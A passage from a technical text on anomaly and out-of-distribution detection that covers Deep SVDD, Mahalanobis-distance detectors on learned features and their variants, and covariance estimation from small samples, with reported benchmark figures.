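Even without collapse, a small ball in a learned feature space is not evidence of a small region of inputs. Suppose two networks map every input in the same direction from the center c, but the second places it at one-tenth the distance. The second network's loss is 1/100 of the first's, apart from the penalty on the weights. In d dimensions, its ball containing 95% of the normal features has 1/10^d of the volume. But both networks rank all inputs in the same order, so with recalibrated thresholds they flag the same ones.

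A fixed kernel or a frozen network sets the reference measure before the user fits the detector. Deep SVDD changes this measure during training, so it can reduce the volume without excluding any more anomalies.

The loss encourages the network to ignore anything that varies among normal inputs. If good parts come in many colours, the network can reduce its loss by ignoring colour. This may help it find scratches, but it may also lead it to accept a part in a colour that the factory has never used. Whether ignoring colour improves detection overall depends on the anomalies, which the loss does not take into account.

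### Trained features against frozen ones

Ruff and colleagues tested Deep SVDD by training on one class of a dataset and treating the others as anomalies. On MNIST's handwritten digits, Deep SVDD averaged an AUROC of 94.8%, against 91.3% for a one-class SVM. On CIFAR-10's photographs, both averaged 64.8%, although the SVM had the advantage of a bandwidth tuned with some labelled test images. In 2018 these results were competitive for a detector trained only on normal images.

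Two years later, Bergman, Cohen and Hoshen used a network trained on ImageNet, left its weights unchanged and measured the distance to the nearest normal features. This raised the CIFAR-10 average to 92.5%. In 2021 Reiss, Cohen and colleagues introduced PANDA, which trains such a network further with the first term of the Deep SVDD loss. To avoid collapse, it either stops early or penalises changes to important weights.

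| Detector | Features | Average AUROC on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| One-class SVM | pixels | 64.8% |
| Deep SVDD | trained on the normal class only | 64.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | ImageNet network, frozen | 92.5% |
| PANDA | ImageNet network, adapted | 96.2% |

Most of the improvement came from the pretrained features, and the one-class loss added less than four points. However, the comparison favours the pretrained networks. ImageNet contains labelled dogs, ships and trucks, so these networks had already learned to recognise many of the objects that served as anomalies, while Deep SVDD had seen only the normal class.

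Industrial inspection is a better test in this respect, because ImageNet has no classes for manufacturing defects. Patch SVDD (Yi and Yoon, 2020) trains features for small image patches and reached an AUROC of 92.1% on MVTec AD. PatchCore and AnomalyDINO both beat this figure with frozen pretrained features, so such features are useful even when their training did not include the anomalies.

Recent detectors still train on normal data, but often don't train the feature network. Dinomaly (Guo and colleagues, 2025) trains a second network to reproduce the features of a frozen DINOv2 and flags images whose features it reproduces poorly. A single model for all fifteen MVTec AD products reached 99.6%. The 2026 comparisons by Janiak and colleagues and by Yahiaoui and colleagues also apply detectors to already trained networks.

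The high scores on MVTec AD do not carry over to harder inspection tasks. On its 2025 successor, MVTec AD 2, which includes transparent parts and changes in lighting, leading methods averaged below 60% on a measure of how well they locate defects.

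## Mahalanobis distance on learned features

Deep SVDD scores a feature by its distance from one centre and treats every direction alike. Mahalanobis distance also starts from a centre, but it compares each deviation with how much the normal data vary in that direction. For a feature z = φ(x), and normal data with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the squared distance is

D²(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

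### The minimum-volume sets of a Gaussian

Suppose the features of normal inputs follow a Gaussian, the multivariate normal distribution. Its density is

f(z) = exp(−D²(z)/2) / √((2π)^d det Σ).

1. The feature z appears only in D²(z), so the density falls as the distance grows.
2. The density level sets are therefore the regions where D²(z) ≤ t. Each is an ellipsoid centred on μ, longest in the directions where the data vary most.
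3. A Gaussian density has no flat parts, so the ellipsoid with mass 1−α is the minimum-volume set.

For Gaussian data, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, so the threshold t is the 1 − α quantile of that distribution. At α = 5%, t is 5.99 in two dimensions and about 834 in 768 dimensions.

Suppose an engineer records a machine's temperature and pressure and rescales both to have mean 0 and variance 1. The two usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. A reading of (2, 2) has D² = 4.2, so the detector accepts it. A reading of (1, −1) is half as far from the mean in Euclidean distance, but it has D² = 20. The detector flags it because high temperature with low pressure is very unusual for this machine.

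Ellipsoids are also the minimum-volume sets of any non-Gaussian density that depends only on D² and falls as D² grows, including some with much heavier tails. Mahalanobis distance can therefore rank inputs correctly even if a single class is not Gaussian. The chi-squared threshold would be wrong in that case, but a calibration set would correct it.

### One shared covariance and many class means

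The features of a classifier usually form one cluster per class, so a single ellipsoid would include the gaps between clusters. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, fit one Gaussian per class instead:

1. Compute the features z₁, …, zₙ of the training images.
2. For each class c, average its features to get the class mean μ_c.
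3. Subtract from each feature its own class mean, and compute one covariance matrix Σ from all these deviations together.
4. For a new image, compute the squared distance D_c²(z) = (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c) to every class mean.
5. Use the smallest of these distances as the novelty score.

Sharing Σ makes the estimate more stable, because an ImageNet class has too few images for a reliable covariance matrix of its own.

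Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussians by the form of the classifier. If every class is Gaussian with the same covariance, the term zᵀΣ⁻¹z is the same for all classes and cancels when we compare their probabilities. The log-probability ratio of two classes is then a linear function of z, as it is in the last layer of a network. But other distributions lead to the same classifier. Multiplying the density of every class at z by the same factor changes how common z is, but not which class is most probable there. A classifier can therefore be perfect even if its features are far from Gaussian.

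In their first test, Lee and colleagues assigned each image to the class with the nearest mean in Mahalanobis distance and found that this was about as accurate as the network's own predictions. This is evidence that the class means and shared covariance separate the classes well but, given the same objection, not that D² measures the density of normal images.

Their detector also has two additions. The first shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that reduces the distance, which separated normal and OOD images better. The second combines the distances from several layers. The table shows the share of SVHN house-number images that each version detected at a 5% false-alarm rate, using a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. ODIN, the best earlier method, adjusts the class probabilities and changes the pixels.

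| Score | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 32.5% |
| ODIN | 86.6% |
| Mahalanobis, last feature layer | 54.5% |
| Mahalanobis, changed pixels | 92.3% |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 91.5% |
| Mahalanobis, both additions | 96.4% |

Without the additions, the distance performed much worse than ODIN. The layer weights come from a logistic regression, which needs examples of both normal and abnormal inputs, real or artificial. Later work has mostly used only the last feature layer.

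### A union of equal ellipsoids

The nearest-class rule accepts an image if its feature vector z lies inside at least one of the ellipsoids D_c²(z) ≤ t, which all have the same size and shape.

This union is close to the minimum-volume set if the classes are equally common, well separated and Gaussian with the same covariance. The two differ when some classes are rare. In the voltage example with 80% zeros and 20% ones, the 95% minimum-volume set flagged 2.7% of the zeros and 14.3% of the ones. The nearest-class rule accepts voltages within 1.96 volts of either mean, so it flags 5% of each class. Its region is 7.84 volts long instead of 7.36, which seems a small increase in return for treating the classes equally.

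Unequal covariances are more harmful. Suppose features have 768 dimensions, and half the classes have a standard deviation of 0.95 in every direction while the other half have 1.05. With a threshold that flags 5% of all normal images, the detector flags about 10% of images from the wider classes and practically none from the narrower ones. The ellipsoids around the narrower classes are larger than necessary, so OOD images can fall inside them.

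### Why low-variance directions dominate the distance

The eigenvectors v₁, …, v_d of Σ are perpendicular directions along which the deviations are uncorrelated, and the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_d are the variances along them. In these coordinates,

D²(z) = Σ (vᵢᵀ(z − μ))²/λᵢ.

In the machine example, the variance is 1.9 in the direction where temperature and pressure rise together and 0.1 in the direction where one rises as the other falls. A deviation in the second direction therefore adds 19 times as much to the squared Mahalanobis distance as an equal deviation in the first.

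Dividing by λᵢ makes every direction contribute equally to D² on average over the training data, however little the data vary in it. In deep features, a few directions often contain most of the variance, but the many others still contribute most of D². Errors in the estimated covariance also distort D² most in these low-variance directions.

In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) tested a network trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set. The OOD images were clearly further than normal images from the class means in the 120 directions with the largest variance, but about as far in the rest. Adding up all the directions obscured this difference, and the AUROC was only 75.0%.

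Discarding the low-variance directions does not work for every network, however. Janiak and colleagues tested detection with different subsets of the directions. One vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K did best with mainly the low-variance directions, while other networks needed only a few high-variance directions or nearly the full set.

### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Ren and colleagues correct the distance by subtracting a second one. They fit another Gaussian, with mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀, to all the training features without using their labels. The novelty score is the smallest value over the classes of

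D_c²(z) − D₀²(z),

where D₀ is the Mahalanobis distance to this broad Gaussian. Apart from a constant, the difference is −2 times the logarithm of p_c(z)/p₀(z), the ratio of the two Gaussian densities. The method is therefore a likelihood ratio with a background model, like the one for bacterial DNA. It assumes that OOD features spread over the same broad area as the normal data but do not gather around the class means.

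Subtracting one distance from the other leaves a score that depends on at most C−1 linear combinations of the features, where C is the number of classes. This is because the covariance Σ₀ is the sum of Σ, which describes variation within classes, and the covariance of the class means, which vary in at most C−1 directions. A CIFAR-10 detector therefore uses at most nine numbers per image.

Those nine numbers were enough to improve near-OOD detection slightly. The table gives AUROC for networks that Ren and colleagues trained from scratch.

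| Normal data and OOD data | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Highest class probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 88.5% | 89.7% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 74.9% | 81.0% | 80.1% |
| Known bacteria, new bacteria | 53.1% | 69.0% | 66.5% |

The relative distance did much better than plain Mahalanobis distance in two cases, but the highest class probability did nearly as well as the relative distance in all three. Replacing the Gaussians with normalizing flows, which can describe more complicated densities, gave 78.3% on CIFAR-100, less than the relative distance with Gaussians. After Ren and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer on CIFAR-100, plain Mahalanobis distance reached 94.4% and the relative version 93.1%, so the correction no longer helped.

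The cancellation makes the accepted region extend without limit in directions where the class means do not differ, so the detector cannot catch OOD images that differ from normal ones only in those directions. This may be why the relative distance does worse on ordinary ResNets for ImageNet, which have 2,048 features but at most 999 directions between class means. In the comparison of 44 networks discussed below, the relative distance had an average FPR@95 of 62.5% on a ResNet-50, against 49.5% for the plain distance.

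The same calculation works on the hidden states of a language model, the vectors it computes from a text. Ren and colleagues tested it with BERT, an early language model, on requests to a virtual assistant that matched none of the assistant's known tasks. With BERT as pretrained, the relative distance raised AUROC from 75.5% to 92.0%. After fine-tuning on the known tasks, the plain distance reached 97.9%, the relative distance 97.6% and the highest class probability 97.0%. The relative distance therefore helped most before the model had learned the task. With a BERT-style model trained on DNA, it still helped after fine-tuning, reaching 72.0% against 55.9% for the plain distance, but the highest class probability did as well as the relative distance.

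### Are deep features Gaussian?

Nearly all samples from the 768-dimensional normal distribution discussed earlier lie in a thin shell. Similarly, if the features of a class are Gaussian with variance spread over many directions, they should all have nearly the same length.

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, tested whether the features of ImageNet networks fit the Gaussian assumption. In SwinV2-B, a transformer with 1,024 features, the lengths of the feature vectors varied far more than expected under the fitted Gaussians, both within and between classes. Plots along several directions also showed much heavier tails than a Gaussian's. The features of a vision transformer trained with "augreg", a particular combination of data augmentation and regularization, were close to Gaussian on both tests.

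After rescaling by Σ, the mean squared difference between a class's variance and the shared variance in a random direction was 0.26 for SwinV2-B and 0.05 for the augreg transformer. A class's variance therefore typically differed from the shared one by about 51% in SwinV2-B and 22% in the augreg transformer. These differences between classes are probably a more serious violation of the method's assumptions than heavy tails, since a single heavy-tailed class can still have the right ellipsoids as its density contours.

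The novelty score then depends misleadingly on feature length. In SwinV2-B, images with longer features received higher scores, whether they were normal or OOD. Many OOD images had short features, so the detector accepted them. Detection improved when Müller and Hein lengthened the OOD features and got worse when they shortened them. Images of a single colour often produce short features, which helps explain why Mahalanobis detectors can miss inputs that look nothing like a photograph.

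### Scaling features to unit length

Müller and Hein's remedy, Mahalanobis++, divides each feature vector by its length before computing the class means, the covariance and the distances. The deep nearest-neighbour detector uses the same scaling. Mahalanobis++ works with a pretrained network and has no hyperparameters to tune.

In SwinV2-B, scaling reduced the departure between class variances from 0.26 to 0.12 and brought the tails closer to a Gaussian's. It also spread false alarms more evenly across classes. At α = 5%, the detector flagged normal test images from 634 of the 1,000 classes before scaling and 728 after. If every image had the same chance of being flagged, the number would be about 900, so considerable differences between classes remained.

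With scaling, the network's FPR@95 on NINCO fell from 58.2% to 31.3%. Müller and Hein also ran 17 tests with artificial images, such as noise and plain colours, and counted a test as failed if the detector accepted at least 10% of the images. Plain Mahalanobis distance failed 5, 10 and 14 tests on three networks, while the scaled version failed none.

Scaling improved the average over five OOD sets for 41 of 44 public ImageNet networks, which included convolutional networks and transformers of many sizes. Two of the three exceptions were augreg transformers. Their feature lengths already behaved as expected under a Gaussian, which supports the explanation based on length. The third exception was an ordinary ResNet-50, whose FPR@95 rose from 49.5% to 52.0%.

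The scaled features are still not strictly Gaussian. They all lie on the surface of a sphere, which has zero volume, so they have no ordinary density. The ellipsoids can usefully describe where the features lie, but the original argument that they are minimum-volume sets no longer holds.

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration*, adjust the covariance for each new input. After scaling the features, they take the part r of the new feature that lies in the low-variance directions and replace Σ with Σ − rrᵀ. They aim to make the distance more sensitive along r. However, if p = rᵀΣ⁻¹r is above 1, the matrix identity for such an update shows that the squared distance cannot increase. If p is much larger than 1, as Guo and colleagues argue it is, the low-variance part of the distance depends almost entirely on the direction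 of r, not its length. The adjustment therefore resembles a second scaling, restricted to those directions. It beat earlier methods in most of their tests, which covered two networks for CIFAR and five for ImageNet.

### Two large comparisons

Janiak and colleagues tested whether unit length is the best choice by replacing each feature z with

z/|z|^β.

Dividing z by |z|^β keeps its direction and changes its length to |z|^(1−β). With β = 0 the features are unchanged, and with β = 1 they all have length 1. With β = 0.5, lengths of 16 and 25 become 4 and 5, so the difference shrinks. A negative β increases the difference.

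The table combines Janiak and colleagues' results for twelve transformers with Müller and Hein's for 44 networks. Both columns give FPR@95 averaged over the five OOD sets of the ImageNet protocol. The ViM detector combines the class scores with the size of the part of the feature vector that lies outside the main directions of the training features. "Tuned length" means that Janiak and colleagues chose β separately for each network, using only normal data.

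| Score | 44 networks, Müller and Hein | 12 transformers, Janiak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 52.7% | 52.7% |
| k-th-neighbour distance | 48.9% | 40.1% |
| ViM | 41.9% | 38.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 37.2% |
| Mahalanobis, unit length | 34.9% | 36.0% |
| Mahalanobis, tuned length | – | 35.3% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% | 37.2% |
| Relative Mahalanobis, unit length | 38.9% | 36.1% |
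| Relative Mahalanobis, tuned length | – | 35.8% |

Scaling features to unit length gave an average gain of 7.6 points in the first comparison and only 1.2 in the second. The choice of networks probably explains much of this difference. The first comparison includes several Swin and ConvNeXt networks with large gains, and a contrastively trained ResNet-50 on which FPR@95 fell from 95.5% to 44.5%. The second includes two vision transformers, pretrained on ImageNet-21K, on which scaling made the plain Mahalanobis distance perform about three points worse. A user with a new network can't tell from the averages alone whether scaling will help.

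Tuning β beat both the unscaled and the unit-length features on seven of the twelve transformers, but the average gain over unit length was only 0.7 points. The best β also varied between OOD sets, so a single value chosen using normal data cannot be best for all of them.

Pretraining made a larger difference than the choice of β. For a vision transformer trained only on ImageNet-1K, plain Mahalanobis distance had an average FPR@95 of 45.7%. With pretraining on the larger ImageNet-21K, the average was 35.7%, and for a larger network with the same pretraining it was 25.3%. But EVA02, another transformer, did worse with this pretraining (40.8%) than without it (37.6%). Higher classification accuracy did not reliably mean a lower FPR@95 either, even when two networks differed in accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

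Some of the benefit of pretraining may not carry over to classes the network has never seen. SSB-hard consists of ImageNet-21K classes, so a network pretrained on ImageNet-21K may have already learned to recognise the classes used as novel in the test.

### Predicting success from normal data

Janiak and colleagues looked for a way to predict which networks suit a Mahalanobis detector without any OOD images. They combined two measurements of the normal features:

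- m is the local intrinsic dimension, estimated from the distances to 50 nearest neighbours and averaged over the data.
- s is the slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the eigenvalues of Σ, sorted from largest to smallest. A steep slope means that variation within classes is concentrated in a few directions.

Networks with a lower product m|s| tended to have better detection performance. Janiak and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off: a higher local dimension can compensate for less compact classes, and vice versa.

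The product is useful as a rough guide, but it is hard to treat as a cause. They choose β for a single network by computing m|s| for values of β from −2 to 2 and picking the most pronounced peak or trough inside that range. This is usually a peak, although a low product was the good sign when they compared different networks. They acknowledge that the two relationships need not agree. The slope s also depends on the number of features. If the eigenvalues fall by a factor of 1,000 from first to last, |s| is about 0.009 with 768 features and 0.007 with 1,024, so part of a difference between networks may come only from their width.

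### Do tighter classes help?

Classifiers trained for a long time tend towards neural collapse, which Papyan and colleagues described in 2020. The features of each class shrink towards the class mean, and the means move to equal distances from one another. Intuitively, tight, well-separated classes should make OOD inputs easier to detect.

Tighter class clusters do not by themselves improve detection with Mahalanobis distance, because the covariance shrinks with the data. Suppose further training halves every normal feature's deviation from its class mean. If OOD features stay where they were, their squared distances quadruple and detection improves. If their deviations also halve, all the distances stay the same. The classifier's training objective contains no OOD inputs, so it does not determine which happens.

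The evidence on whether tighter classes help Mahalanobis distance is mixed. In tests by Sun and colleagues on CIFAR-10, contrastive training, which tightens the classes, more than halved the distance's FPR@95. But when Ren and colleagues trained a classifier for bacterial DNA from 50,000 to 500,000 steps, its accuracy on the training data rose from 88.6% to nearly 100%, while the AUROC of the plain distance fell from 66.2% to 53.1%. The relative distance improved over the same period. Ren and colleagues did not measure how tight the classes became, so collapse is only a possible explanation for the drop.

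*Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) tested tightness more directly with CenterLoss, which penalises the distance between features and their class centres during training. On CIFAR-10, average AUROC was 93.7% with the penalty and 94.8% without it. This is weak evidence that tight classes are harmful. The comparison used one training run of each kind, and five runs with the penalty had a spread of ±0.85 points, so chance could explain much of the gap. The final score also came from a small network trained on noise and some SVHN images, and two of the three test sets were noise and SVHN.

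*MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) uses the pattern that collapse produces, without changing the network's training. A normal image should be close to one class mean and far from the others, so its distances to the classes should vary widely. An OOD image is often fairly far from every mean. MahaVar therefore adds the variance of these distances to the nearest-class score from Mahalanobis++. It outperformed the earlier Mahalanobis detectors on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

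The extra variance term helps only if the distances to the other classes add information beyond the distance to the nearest one. If an image is at squared distance a from its nearest class mean and at b from each of the other C−1, the variance is (C−1)(b−a)²/C². If b were the same for every image, the variance would rank images exactly as a does. Under perfect collapse, the variance would therefore add less if OOD images, like in-distribution ones, were equally far from the other classes.

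The number of features also limits how far collapse can go. Equal distances between C class means require at least C−1 dimensions, so the 1,000 classes of ImageNet need 999. ViT-B has only 768 features, so it cannot reach this arrangement. Kim and Yoon give this as a reason the variance separates normal from OOD images less clearly on such networks.

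## Estimating the covariance from few samples

A Mahalanobis detector estimates the mean and the covariance matrix from the normal sample. The mean is easier to estimate. For Gaussian features with d = 768 dimensions, a mean estimated from n = 1,500 inputs has an average squared Mahalanobis distance from the true mean of d/n, or about 0.5. This error hardly matters, because a typical normal input is at a squared distance of 768. The covariance matrix is harder to estimate because it has 295,296 separate entries, and the detector uses its inverse, which can turn small errors into large ones.

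### Why the smallest eigenvalues are too small

The usual estimate of Σ is the sample covariance

S = (1/(n−1)) Σᵢ (zᵢ − z̄)(zᵢ − z̄)ᵀ,

where z̄ is the sample mean. The n deviations zᵢ − z̄ add up to zero, so they span at most n−1 directions, and the rank of S is at most n−1. If n is no larger than d, the sample does not vary at all in at least one direction. S then has an eigenvalue of zero and no inverse. This happens, for example, with the ResNet-50 features of a single ImageNet class.

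With more inputs than dimensions, S usually has an inverse, but that inverse can be a poor estimate of the true inverse covariance. The eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue is the direction in which the sample varied least, and new inputs will usually vary more in that direction.

The Marchenko-Pastur law describes the size of this error. Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction, and n and d grow together with d/n fixed below 1. The eigenvalues of S then spread over the interval from

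a = (1 − √(d/n))² to b = (1 + √(d/n))²,

although every true eigenvalue is 1. Their density at x, in the form given by Robinson and Latimer (2025), in *Spectrally Robust Covariance Shrinkage for Hotelling's T² in High Dimensions*, is

√((x − a)(b − x)) / (2π(d/n)x).

For d = 768 and n = 1,500, the eigenvalue interval runs from 0.08 to 2.94. The squared distance divides squared deviations by these eigenvalues, so it exaggerates them by a factor of about 12 in the direction with the smallest eigenvalue.

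### Why training inputs look too close

Using the same inputs to estimate S and to establish which distances are normal makes those distances misleading. This happens, for example, with one Gaussian class when d = 768 and n = 1,500.

1. The squared distances of the training inputs always add up to (n−1)d, so their average is (n−1)d/n, or about 767.
2. No training input can have a squared distance above (n−1)²/n, which is about 1,498. An extreme input increases the estimated variance in its own direction, and this limits its distance.
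3. A new normal input has no influence on S. Its squared distance averages d(n²−1)/(n(n−d−2)), or about 1,578.

The average new input is therefore further from the mean than any training input can be. A threshold that accepts 95% of the training inputs is about 812, and almost every new normal input exceeds it. The problem disappears slowly as the sample grows, as the table shows.

| Training inputs n | Eigenvalues of S when all true ones are 1 | Average squared distance, training | Average squared distance, new normal | New normal inputs flagged when 5% of training inputs are |
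|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 0.08 to 2.94 | 767 | 1,578 | 100% |
| 7,680 | 0.47 to 1.73 | 768 | 854 | 69% |
| 50,000 | 0.77 to 1.26 | 768 | 780 | 10% |
| 1,200,000 | 0.95 to 1.05 | 768 | 768 | 5% |

The true covariance does not affect these distances, provided it is invertible, because applying any invertible linear map to the features also transforms S in a way that leaves every Mahalanobis distance the same.

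Steps 1 and 2 are algebra and hold for any data with an invertible S. Step 3 follows from an exact result for Gaussian data, which the textbook chapter *Multivariate Control Charts* uses to monitor factories. The squared distance of a new normal input has the distribution of

[d(n²−1)/(n(n−d))] × F,

where F follows an F-distribution with d and n−d degrees of freedom. This requires n > d, and the training inputs and the new input must be independent draws from the same multivariate normal distribution. Features with heavy tails do not meet this condition.

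For Gaussian data, the training distances instead follow a scaled beta distribution. The quantity nD²/(n−1)² is beta-distributed with parameters d/2 and (n−d−1)/2, a result that Williams, Woodall and colleagues credit to Wilks (1963) and Gnanadesikan and Kettenring (1972) in *On the Distribution of Hotelling's T² Statistic Based on the Successive Differences*. The chi-squared distribution applies only when the true mean and covariance are known. At n = 1,500, its 5% threshold of 834 would flag practically every new normal input.

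One remedy is to treat new and training inputs alike. *Class Distillation with Mahalanobis Contrast* (2025) adds the new input to the sample, recomputes the mean and covariance from all n+1 inputs, and compares the resulting distance with the beta distribution. The new input then reduces its own distance, as the training inputs do. The threshold still relies on the Gaussian assumption.

The other remedy is to leave each training input out when computing its distance. This does not require refitting. If b = nD²/(n−1)² for a training input, leaving it out gives a squared distance of

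[n(n−2)/(n−1)] × b/(1−b).

In the example, this raises the average training distance from 767 to about 1,575, close to the average for new inputs. The formula holds without the Gaussian assumption. Scoring a separate calibration set also avoids the bias.

### What a better threshold cannot repair

A corrected threshold restores the false-alarm rate, but S also makes the ranking of inputs worse. In the Gaussian example with equal variances, every direction should get the same weight. S gives some directions far too much weight, and random variation along them obscures the effect of a real change.

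Suppose OOD inputs have the same covariance as normal ones but a mean shifted by 10 units in a random direction. With the true covariance, the AUROC is about 0.96. It falls to 0.88 when S is estimated from 1,500 inputs, and to about 0.63 with 800. Estimating the covariance multiplies the gap between the two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations, by about √(1−d/n). At n = 50,000 this factor is 0.99, so the ranking is almost as good as with the true covariance. However, a threshold set on training distances still doubles the false-alarm rate.

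### Replacing the inverse

Several estimators can take the place of S⁻¹ when the sample is small.

The pseudoinverse inverts only the non-zero eigenvalues of S, so directions with an eigenvalue of zero add nothing to the distance. With 60 inputs and 768 features, there are at least 709 such directions, and an OOD input that differs from the training mean only in those directions has a distance of zero. If n is no larger than d and S has rank n−1, every training input has a squared distance of exactly (n−1)²/n, so the training distances can't be used to tell which training inputs are unusual.

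A diagonal covariance keeps the variance of each feature and sets all correlations to zero. It has only d entries to estimate, but when features are correlated it can rank an ordinary point as more novel than an unusual one. In the machine example with correlated temperature and pressure, it gives the ordinary reading (2, 2) a squared distance of 8 and the unusual reading (1, −1) a squared distance of only 2.

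Shrinkage averages S with a multiple of the identity matrix I:

S_w = (1−w)S + w(tr S/d)I.

Here tr S/d is the average eigenvalue of S, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. The eigenvectors stay the same, and each eigenvalue moves a fraction w of the way towards the average. The resulting matrix is invertible for any w above zero, even if n is smaller than d. In the Gaussian example with 1,500 inputs, w = 0.1 raises the smallest eigenvalue from 0.08 to 0.17.

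Ledoit and Wolf's 2004 method chooses w from the data, aiming to minimise the expected squared error between the entries of S_w and Σ. The best w is the fraction of the total squared difference between S and a multiple of the identity that is due to sampling noise. This fraction is close to one if the true variances are all equal.

However, accurate entries do not guarantee an accurate inverse. Suppose 10 of the 768 directions have a variance of 100 and the rest have a variance of 1. With n = 1,500, the squared error depends mostly on the large variances, so the best w is only about 0.02. Shrinkage then raises the smallest eigenvalue from about 0.08 to 0.13, which is still nearly eight times too small.

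Another option is to remove directions from the feature space. *ReMaD* (2026) considers large pretrained models whose features cover much more than the data at hand. The training features may then occupy only a small part of the space, and inverting their covariance magnifies noise in the rest. *ReMaD* reduces the feature space before computing distances and leaves the network unchanged. This suits a small sample, but it can remove the only directions in which an anomaly differs from normal data.

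### An experiment with five examples per class

Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, tested whether poor features or a poor covariance makes the distance fail on small samples. Their detector has to recognise requests to a voice assistant that match none of its known intents, such as setting an alarm. They proceeded as follows:

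1. Fine-tune RoBERTa, a language model with 768 features, on five examples of each intent in the ROSTD dataset.
2. Compute the features of all 30,000 or so training requests with this network.
3. Estimate the covariance from different numbers of these requests.
4. Measure how well each version of the Mahalanobis distance detects OOD requests.

When the covariance was estimated from 60 requests, the AUROC was 85.0%. With 30,000 requests, it rose to 98.9%, close to the 99.8% of a network trained on the full dataset, and FPR@95 fell from 75.4% to 4.9%. The features learned from five examples per intent were therefore good enough, and most of the errors came from the covariance estimate.

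Most of the improvement came by the time the covariance was estimated from 400 requests. A matrix estimated from 400 requests still has no inverse in 768 dimensions, so the missing inverse cannot be the whole explanation. Fine-tuning may also have contributed, because it pulls the features of the training examples together. A covariance estimated from those examples may therefore be too small for new requests, however many examples are used.

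A new service does not have 30,000 requests, so Talur and colleagues then compared estimators that use only the few available examples. The table gives the average AUROC over 20 random training sets. The first four rows use five examples per intent and the last uses ten.

| Dataset | Examples | Pseudoinverse | Diagonal | Shrinkage, w = 0.1 | Ledoit-Wolf | Highest class probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
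| ROSTD, 3 broad intents | 15 | 71.4% | 94.8% | 94.9% | 94.9% | 93.0% |
| SNIPS, 5 intents | 25 | 76.6% | 90.5% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 89.3% |
| ROSTD, all intents | 60 | 85.1% | 93.9% | 94.4% | 94.3% | 92.1% |
| CLINC150, 150 intents | 750 | 94.3% | 94.4% | 94.8% | 94.8% | 94.1% |
| CLINC150, 150 intents | 1,500 | 96.1% | 95.7% | 96.1% | 96.0% | 95.3% |

On the full set of ROSTD intents, shrinkage raised the AUROC from 85.1% to 94.4%, about two thirds of the improvement from using 30,000 requests. The exact choice of estimator mattered little. Even the diagonal covariance, which ignores every correlation, came within about half a point of shrinkage on the small samples, so the correlations estimated from so few examples evidently did more harm than good.

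The repaired distances were only slightly better than much simpler scores. On ROSTD, the energy score, which is computed from the classifier's raw outputs, reached 93.9%, and the results for shrinkage had a standard deviation of 2.9 points between training sets. Shrinkage made Mahalanobis distance usable on small samples, but these results are weak evidence that it beats the alternatives there.

With 750 examples and 768 features, the Gaussian example predicts a very poor ranking, but the pseudoinverse reached 94.3% on CLINC150. OOD requests may differ from normal ones by much more than the 10 units in that example.

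In Li and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, shrinkage improved detection but worsened the fit to normal data, so better detection after shrinkage is not always due to less sampling noise. The comparison between 60 and 30,000 requests is therefore better evidence than the gain from shrinkage that the small-sample covariance was the problem.

### Shrinking each eigenvalue by a different amount

Nonlinear shrinkage can correct each eigenvalue separately, whereas linear shrinkage uses one weight for all of them. It keeps the eigenvectors u₁, …, u_d of S and replaces the factor 1/λᵢ in the squared distance with f(λᵢ), where f is a chosen function. The sample eigenvalue λᵢ usually differs from the true variance uᵢᵀΣuᵢ along uᵢ. Ledoit and Wolf found ways to estimate these true variances from all the sample eigenvalues. If all the true variances are 1, every corrected eigenvalue is close to 1.

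Robinson and Latimer choose f for detection instead. They study Hotelling's T², a test that uses the squared Mahalanobis distance with an estimated mean and covariance. Their f maximises the average increase in the score caused by an anomaly, divided by the standard deviation of the score for normal inputs. The main results apply as n and d grow with d/n fixed below 1:

- The centred and rescaled score approaches a normal distribution, and its tail has a bound from which a user can set a false-alarm rate.
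- For Gaussian data, the chosen f gives the highest detection rate of any sufficiently regular f at every false-alarm rate.
- For other data with light tails, it maximises a lower bound on the detection rate.

These results also assume that normal inputs are linear mixtures of independent components with light tails, and that an anomaly shifts the mean without changing the covariance. Robinson and Latimer only outline a method for d larger than n, so the theorems do not cover 60 requests with 768 features.

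The best f also depends on the directions in which anomalies are likely to differ from normal data. Robinson and Latimer model the shift as a random Gaussian vector whose covariance the user must supply. The user can make all directions equally likely, or give the shift the same covariance as the normal data, so that anomalies tend to differ in the directions where normal inputs already vary most. The user cannot tell from a single new input which choice is right.

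In simulations with 200 dimensions and 300 training inputs, the method's advantage grew as the true variances became more unequal. It gained up to 50% in detection rate over leading competitors at a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. The assumption about anomalies mattered more on real data, where the task was detecting people in a laboratory from 182 radio signal strengths. With 200 training inputs, several competitors beat the version that treats all directions as equally likely. The version that matches the normal covariance did about as well as Ledoit and Wolf's 2022 nonlinear estimator. That estimator may be the safer default because it needs no assumption about anomalies.

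### One covariance or one per class

Sharing one covariance matrix between all classes, as Lee and colleagues do, also reduces sampling error. With 1.2 million ImageNet images and 768 features, d/n is about 0.0006, so sampling error almost disappears. Separate matrices for 1,000 classes would have 295 million distinct entries in total, and each matrix would be estimated from about 1,200 images.

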